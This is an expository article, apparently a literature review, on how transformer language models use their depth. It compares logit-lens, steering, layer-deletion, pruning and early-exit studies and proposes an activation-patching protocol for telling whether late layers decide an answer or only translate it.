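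The answer has reversed, but the state's length is still √1.25, and the output subspace still contains all of it. Even the direction that separates A from B holds 20% of the squared length before and after, because squaring discards the sign. The share along B's unembedding vector rises from 36% to 100%, but it also rises, from 0 to 100%, when the translating network outputs B. A rise along the output's unembedding vector therefore doesn't distinguish a decision from a translation.

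Late layers can also refine a prediction. If the last layer moves the state from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1), A's probability rises from 73% to 88% and the order of the tokens stays the same. Different tests respond differently to these three kinds of last layer:

| Test | Translation | Refinement | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the output subspace rises in the last layer | Yes | No | No |
| LM head finds the final answer before the last layer | No | Yes | No |
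| A trained affine lens can find it there | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the state from there into another run transfers the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleting the last layer changes the top token | Yes, all three tie | No | Yes |

The last layer is translating rather than deciding if the state before it already determines the answer. If the last layer reversed A and B for every prompt, it would only be translating, and an affine lens could learn the reversal. In the decision case, prompts with and without "not" have the same state before the last layer, so no lens can distinguish them.

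### Steering the input month and the last token

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, intervened at every layer to find where models switch from processing the context to forming a prediction. Their 144 prompts combined 12 intervals with 12 starting months, as in "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is". They took the month with the highest logit as the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 95% of the prompts, Mistral 7B on 85% and Qwen2.5 7B on 70%.

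The researchers compared two kinds of steering (adding a vector to a state while the model runs). In one, they steered the input month from March to June. They averaged the states at the month's position over all prompts with March, did the same for June, and added the June average minus the March average at that position. If later layers still use the input month from that position, the answer should move from July towards October.

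To steer the last token, they grouped the prompts by the model's answer and averaged the states at the last position. They then added the difference between the October and July averages at that position. For both kinds, they measured

effect = change in (logit of the new answer − logit of the old answer)

In all three models, steering the input month had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and steering the last token did in the last third. Steering the interval word instead of the month also worked only in the earlier layers.

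The task's balanced design makes the last-token result more informative. Twelve prompts lead to each answer, and each starting month and each interval occurs exactly once among them. If the contributions of the month alone and the interval alone are additive, subtracting one answer's average state from another's cancels them, and the difference mostly reflects the answer. When steering with this difference works, the last position probably represents the answer itself and not just the two inputs. The balance is exact only for a model that answers every prompt correctly, so this reasoning is weaker for Qwen.

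### Does late steering have to work?

One objection is that steering the last token in a late layer must work because little computation follows. After the last layer, the steering vector is the difference between the average final states for two answers, so adding it moves the logits towards the new answer almost by definition. Steering the input month after the last layer must fail, because no attention heads remain to carry the change to the last position.

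The architecture also fixes the other end of both curves. Before the first layer, the last position contains the embedding of "is" in every prompt, so the averages are identical and the last-token steering vector is zero. In any transformer that solves the task, one effect will therefore fall with depth and the other will rise, so the crossover itself is unsurprising.

However, the architecture doesn't determine where they cross. Two thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, about ten of its 32 layers remain. Their attention heads could use the original month, which is still in the text, to restore the original answer, but steering the last token still works. Steering the month's position has little effect by then, so the last position seems to have received most of the information needed for the answer.

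This still doesn't show where the model did the sum. The month comes after the interval in the prompt, so the state at the month's position could contain the answer before attention moves it to the end. Grouping the prompts by answer and steering the state at the month's position would test this.

Direct logit attribution can also help address the objection by measuring how much of the steering vector's effect comes through the residual connection alone. The rest comes from later layers responding to the vector and from the change in the final normalization's divisor. If the vector already works when added at two thirds of the depth but has little direct effect from that point, the later layers must be converting it into a form that the LM head can read.

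*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) makes this plausible for Qwen. It applied the logit lens to versions of Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. The lens's top five tokens overlapped with the model's final top five by more than 30% only from about layer 25 to 27 onwards. If the two results can be combined, the answer is in place by about layer 19, two thirds of the way through the model. That is at least six layers before the LM head can decode much of it, as in the constructed translation. But the two studies used different tasks and criteria, so confirming this would require running both tests on the same prompts.

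### The roles of angle and norm

Haim and McNamee then tested the direction of a state separately from its length, or norm. Replacing the state's direction with the target group's average direction, while keeping the original length, still worked at the last position in the last third of the network. Rescaling the state to the target group's average length failed at every layer and for every kind of steering.

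They found a similar difference in ordinary text. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages in each of several conditions, compared pairs of states from different passages, and correlated the distance between two states with the KL divergence between their predictions. In the last third of the network, the angle between states belonging to different words began to track that divergence. The straight-line distance, which also depends on the states' lengths, showed no stable relationship with it. In passages with shuffled words, the angle showed no consistent relationship either.

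Haim and McNamee explain the steering results by writing each logit as the product of the state's length and a term that depends only on its direction, so the length acts like a softmax temperature. However, their explanation leaves out the final normalization. Because of that normalization, rescaling the final state can't change even the model's confidence.

In earlier layers, the state's length still matters indirectly, because a longer state changes direction less when later blocks add to it. But rescaling to a group average may be too small a change to reveal this effect, since the length varied by only 2–4% between prompts in Guda's short questions. Doubling or halving the length at each layer would be a better test.

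Changing only the direction at the month's or interval's position failed at every layer, which is more puzzling. The blocks in these models normalize their inputs, so what they compute depends almost entirely on direction. Giving a March state the average direction of June states should therefore have almost the same effect as changing the word, at least in the first layers. Replacing the direction does erase whatever distinguishes one March prompt from another, which steering by addition keeps. That loss could explain a failure in the middle layers, but it is unlikely to explain one in the first layers.

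Projection strength also depends only on the state's direction, but it measures just the angle between the state and a subspace. In the constructed decision, the state turns by 53° while its angle to the output subspace stays at zero, so its projection strength does not change.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues based their four-stage hypothesis partly on experiments in which they deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. They measured the effects on a million tokens of text. Across these interventions, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust.

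The main exception was deleting or swapping the first layer, which made the output close to uniform. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia, but mostly left the predictions of GPT-2 models unchanged. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one.

If f(h) and g(h) are what two neighbouring layers add to a state h, the two orders give

normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

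swapped order: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If neither layer's output depends on the other's, both expressions equal h + f(h) + g(h), and the swap has no effect. A swap therefore measures how much two layers depend on each other, not how important they are. Two layers could each contribute half of a decision and still swap places without any effect.

Pythia's last two layers clearly depend on each other. We would expect a nearly uniform output if the swap disrupted a translation, since the constructed network's three tokens also tie when its last layer is missing. But the output could be explained equally well if the last layer normally removes a long vector that the LM head doesn't read. When that layer runs one step early, anything the other layer then adds to the vector stays in the state, and the final normalization shrinks all the logits.

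Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is generally more robust because it was trained with dropout, which probably encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. GPT-2 also differs from Pythia in running attention and the MLP one after the other within a layer, rather than in parallel, and in using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Lad and colleagues don't identify which difference matters. Comparing the robustness of the two versions of Pythia-160M that Stolfo and colleagues studied, one trained with dropout and one without, would directly test the dropout explanation.

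### Do later layers compute anything new?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether layers build on one another's results. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer, let the rest of the network run, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

relative change = |contribution before − contribution after| / |contribution before|

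They kept the largest value over all positions and prompts, so that a dependence that appears only occasionally would still count.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, although layers in both halves were about equally important for the output. They also skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a second-half layer this way had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the current token and doesn't compute results for other layers or positions to use.

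The experiment is good evidence against long chains of reasoning in the second half, because each step in a chain would depend on the one before. It's weaker evidence that these layers only refine the prediction, since a layer that reverses the order of tokens A and B would also change the output without affecting later layers or later positions. Recording how often skipping a late layer changes the top token, as well as how much it shifts the probabilities, would help distinguish layers that refine a prediction from layers that decide it.

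Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems lead to deeper computation. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. It didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to connect to answer a question. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty, so they could have missed a small increase.

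They then trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. However, they measured the error relative to the length of the whole state, so a map can have a low error and still miss small components. Even a small component can decide between the leading candidates, and the part that the maps fail to predict may be what makes the larger model more capable.

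The architecture allows models to use different depths for different problems. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. They used even more layers for the answers when trained to predict only the answers and not the questions.

### Three measures of where computation ends

Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to define three measures of "effective depth". The first is the layer where blocks' outputs, on average, change from pointing against the state to pointing along it, which they interpret as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. The second is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the lens's top five tokens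 first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

For the 64-layer model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Layer (counting from 0) | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs start to strengthen the state | 43 | 69% |
| KL divergence falls below half its maximum | 60 | 95% |
| Top five tokens overlap by more than 30% | 61 | 97% |

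The switch to strengthening comes 17 layers before the LM head can read much of the prediction. Using the rise in readability to locate the computation would therefore place it about a quarter of the network later than using the switch would. Neither measure shows which layer determined the prediction. Late layers can also still erase parts of the state after the switch. Gerstner and Schütze found that many late MLP neurons subtract what they detect, which can happen even if a block's total output points along the state.

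The outputs started to strengthen the state at roughly the same fraction of depth in models of different sizes. This fraction also changed little between easy and hard tasks, and between ordinary models and models trained to reason at length. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL measure gave layers 20 and 24 on two of the tasks and layer 1 on the third.

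### More layers, smaller steps

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) found that each layer does less in deeper Pythia models. Most middle layers turn the state by a similar small angle, and the average angle is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This is what we would expect if deeper models spread the same work over more layers, rather than using the extra layers for new steps of computation that shallower models can't do.

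They also fitted a formula for the training loss to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling. With m for the width, ℓ for the number of layers and D for the amount of training data, the formula is

loss = c₁ / m^0.98 + c₂ / ℓ^1.2 + c₃ / D^0.30 + constant

The exponent for depth has an uncertainty of 0.3, so it is consistent with 1. If the exponent is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

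Liu and colleagues explain this by averaging. Suppose each of ℓ layers estimates the same change to the state and contributes 1/ℓ of its estimate. If each estimate has an independent error of size e, the errors partly cancel and add up to about e/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the error's contribution to the loss is proportional to e²/ℓ. In small networks trained to imitate a deeper network whose layers had unrelated weights, the loss followed the same 1/ℓ pattern. When the deeper network's layers all had the same weights, the loss eventually fell much faster, roughly as 1/ℓ³. These results support averaging, but Liu and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms that lead to the same scaling.

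Under averaging, no single layer determines the model's output. If ten layers each add a tenth of the evidence for A, the top token may change to A at the sixth layer, even though that layer adds no more than the others. A sudden change in the logit lens can therefore come from evidence that accumulates gradually across layers.

The last layer doesn't fit the averaging pattern. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers each turn the state by nearly 90°. The constructed translation also turns the state by 90°, while the constructed decision turns it by only 53°. A large rotation therefore doesn't indicate a decision. Liu and colleagues allow that different groups of layers may have different functions. When they traced how Pythia-12B completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", they found that one group of layers retrieved information about the building and a later group extracted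 the city. Averaging could happen within each group.

### A late layer can add a real step

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that combine two steps, such as finding the opposite of "fast" and capitalizing it to get "Slow". The prompt gave five worked examples of the combined task without naming either step. With the logit lens, the intermediate answer "slow" often peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

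The lens alone can't show whether the late change is a second step or a delayed translation of an answer the model already had. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore blocked attention to the worked examples from a chosen layer onwards, in 15 such tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they blocked it early enough, the model often gave an intermediate answer, and when they blocked it later, the model gave the final one. So the layers in between still needed the examples to apply the second step. This is closer to the constructed decision, because the last position didn't yet have all the information it needed.

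They also averaged the last-position states from prompts for a combined task and inserted the average into prompts that asked for one of the steps and gave no examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered an average of 66% of the benefit of worked examples across six tasks, with 92% for finding opposites but only 24% for capitalizing. These figures use the best layer for each step, so they show that a state can carry a reusable instruction, but not the depth at which the model normally uses it.

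These results don't necessarily conflict with the depth score, because a model can use the same range of layers on average for many questions even if the steps within that range follow a fixed order.

The choice between fixed options may also happen late. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens ranked "positive" above "negative" in sentiment questions, on average, until the last layer. In multiple-choice questions, the top-ranked letter kept changing through the later layers. Both sets of options had reached the top ranks by the middle of the network, so a projection onto the options' unembedding vectors might change little while later layers determine which one ranks first. Their experiment patching states between tasks tested whether the model answered with a letter or a sentiment word, but not which letter it chose. Patching states between two multiple-choice questions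 with different correct letters would test that choice.

### Removing late layers and stopping early

Layer pruning, which removes whole layers from a trained model, offers related evidence. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier results in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification tasks after losing 20–25% of their layers. This didn't consistently hold for tasks such as grade-school mathematics, where a model has to write out several steps.

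Pruning can hurt long answers more than short ones because small errors add up. If pruning gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that ruins the answer, a one-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution does so only 13% of the time. Some researchers conclude that deeper layers are important for reasoning, but a larger drop on tasks with long solutions doesn't show that the pruned layers performed the reasoning.

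*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tests pruned models on questions that the original model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. The pruned models often failed to produce the answer but still chose it from the list. This suggests that pruning can damage the production of an answer more than the knowledge behind it, much as removing the translating layer would. However, choosing is easier because the list supplies the answer's wording and limits the alternatives, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The comparison is evidence about late layers only to the extent that pruning removes them.

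Early exit stops the computation at an intermediate layer when the prediction looks certain enough. It works best for tokens that are easy to predict. When Gupta and colleagues decoded layer 10 with the tuned lens, the top token matched the final layer's top token almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compares early exit in recent models and Llama-2 7B. It argues that newer training methods and architectures can shift computation towards later layers, so intermediate states may no longer approximate the final output well. Early exit could also work less well if newer models compute their answers just as early but represent them in directions that the LM head can't decode. Comparing early exit with and without a trained lens would distinguish these explanations. If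 the trained lens closed most of the gap, it would be more likely that newer models compute their answers early and translate them for the LM head later.

### A protocol that combines three tests

Measuring projection, applying a trained lens and patching activations on the same prompts would avoid some of these ambiguities. Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. The months task suits such an experiment well, because the possible answers are known in advance and each is the correct answer to several prompts.

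To compare the projection with chance, we can subtract the average of the twelve months' folded unembedding vectors from each vector and use QR to find the 11-dimensional subspace they span. At every layer, we measure the share of the last position's state in this subspace and compare it with the share in subspaces built the same way from twelve other capitalized words. We also record the signed difference between the logit-lens scores of the correct month and its closest rival, because a squared projection can't reveal a reversal.

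We can train a tuned lens for each layer on ordinary text, so that it can't memorize the 144 answers, and record the first layer at which the lens ranks the correct month above the other eleven. We then apply the lenses to states from unrelated prompts. If a lens still favours particular months, that bias comes from the lens.

Activation patching can test this by copying the last position's state from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt with a different answer, one layer at a time, and recording how often the model then gives the donor prompt's answer. As a control, the copied state can come from a prompt with the same answer but a different month and interval. For example, copying the state from "Two months from March" into "Four months from January" should leave the answer as May. Repeating the experiment at the month's position would test whether the answer forms there first.

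At a given layer, the results could combine as follows:

| Patching transfers the answer | Trained lens finds it | LM head finds it | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The last position still needs information from elsewhere |
| No | Yes | No | The lens is guessing from something that goes along with the answer |
| Yes | No | No | The state has what it needs, but later layers must still combine it |
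| Yes | Yes | No | The answer is settled, and later layers translate it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer is settled and readable, and later layers mainly refine it |

The two lenses show what can be read from a state, and patching tests whether the model uses that information. The lenses are still needed because patching can produce the same answer whether the state contains the answer itself or only its ingredients. For example, if the last position contains "four" and "March" but not yet "July", copying its state will still make the recipient answer July.

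A failed transfer is harder to interpret because the recipient's remaining attention heads can still attend to its own prompt and may restore its original answer, even if the donor's state contained a finished answer. Blocking attention from the last position to the recipient's month and interval in the layers after the copy would test for this. If the donor's answer still appeared only when the state was copied at the last few layers, and copying from the month's position at earlier layers didn't transfer it either, the late layers would probably be computing the answer.
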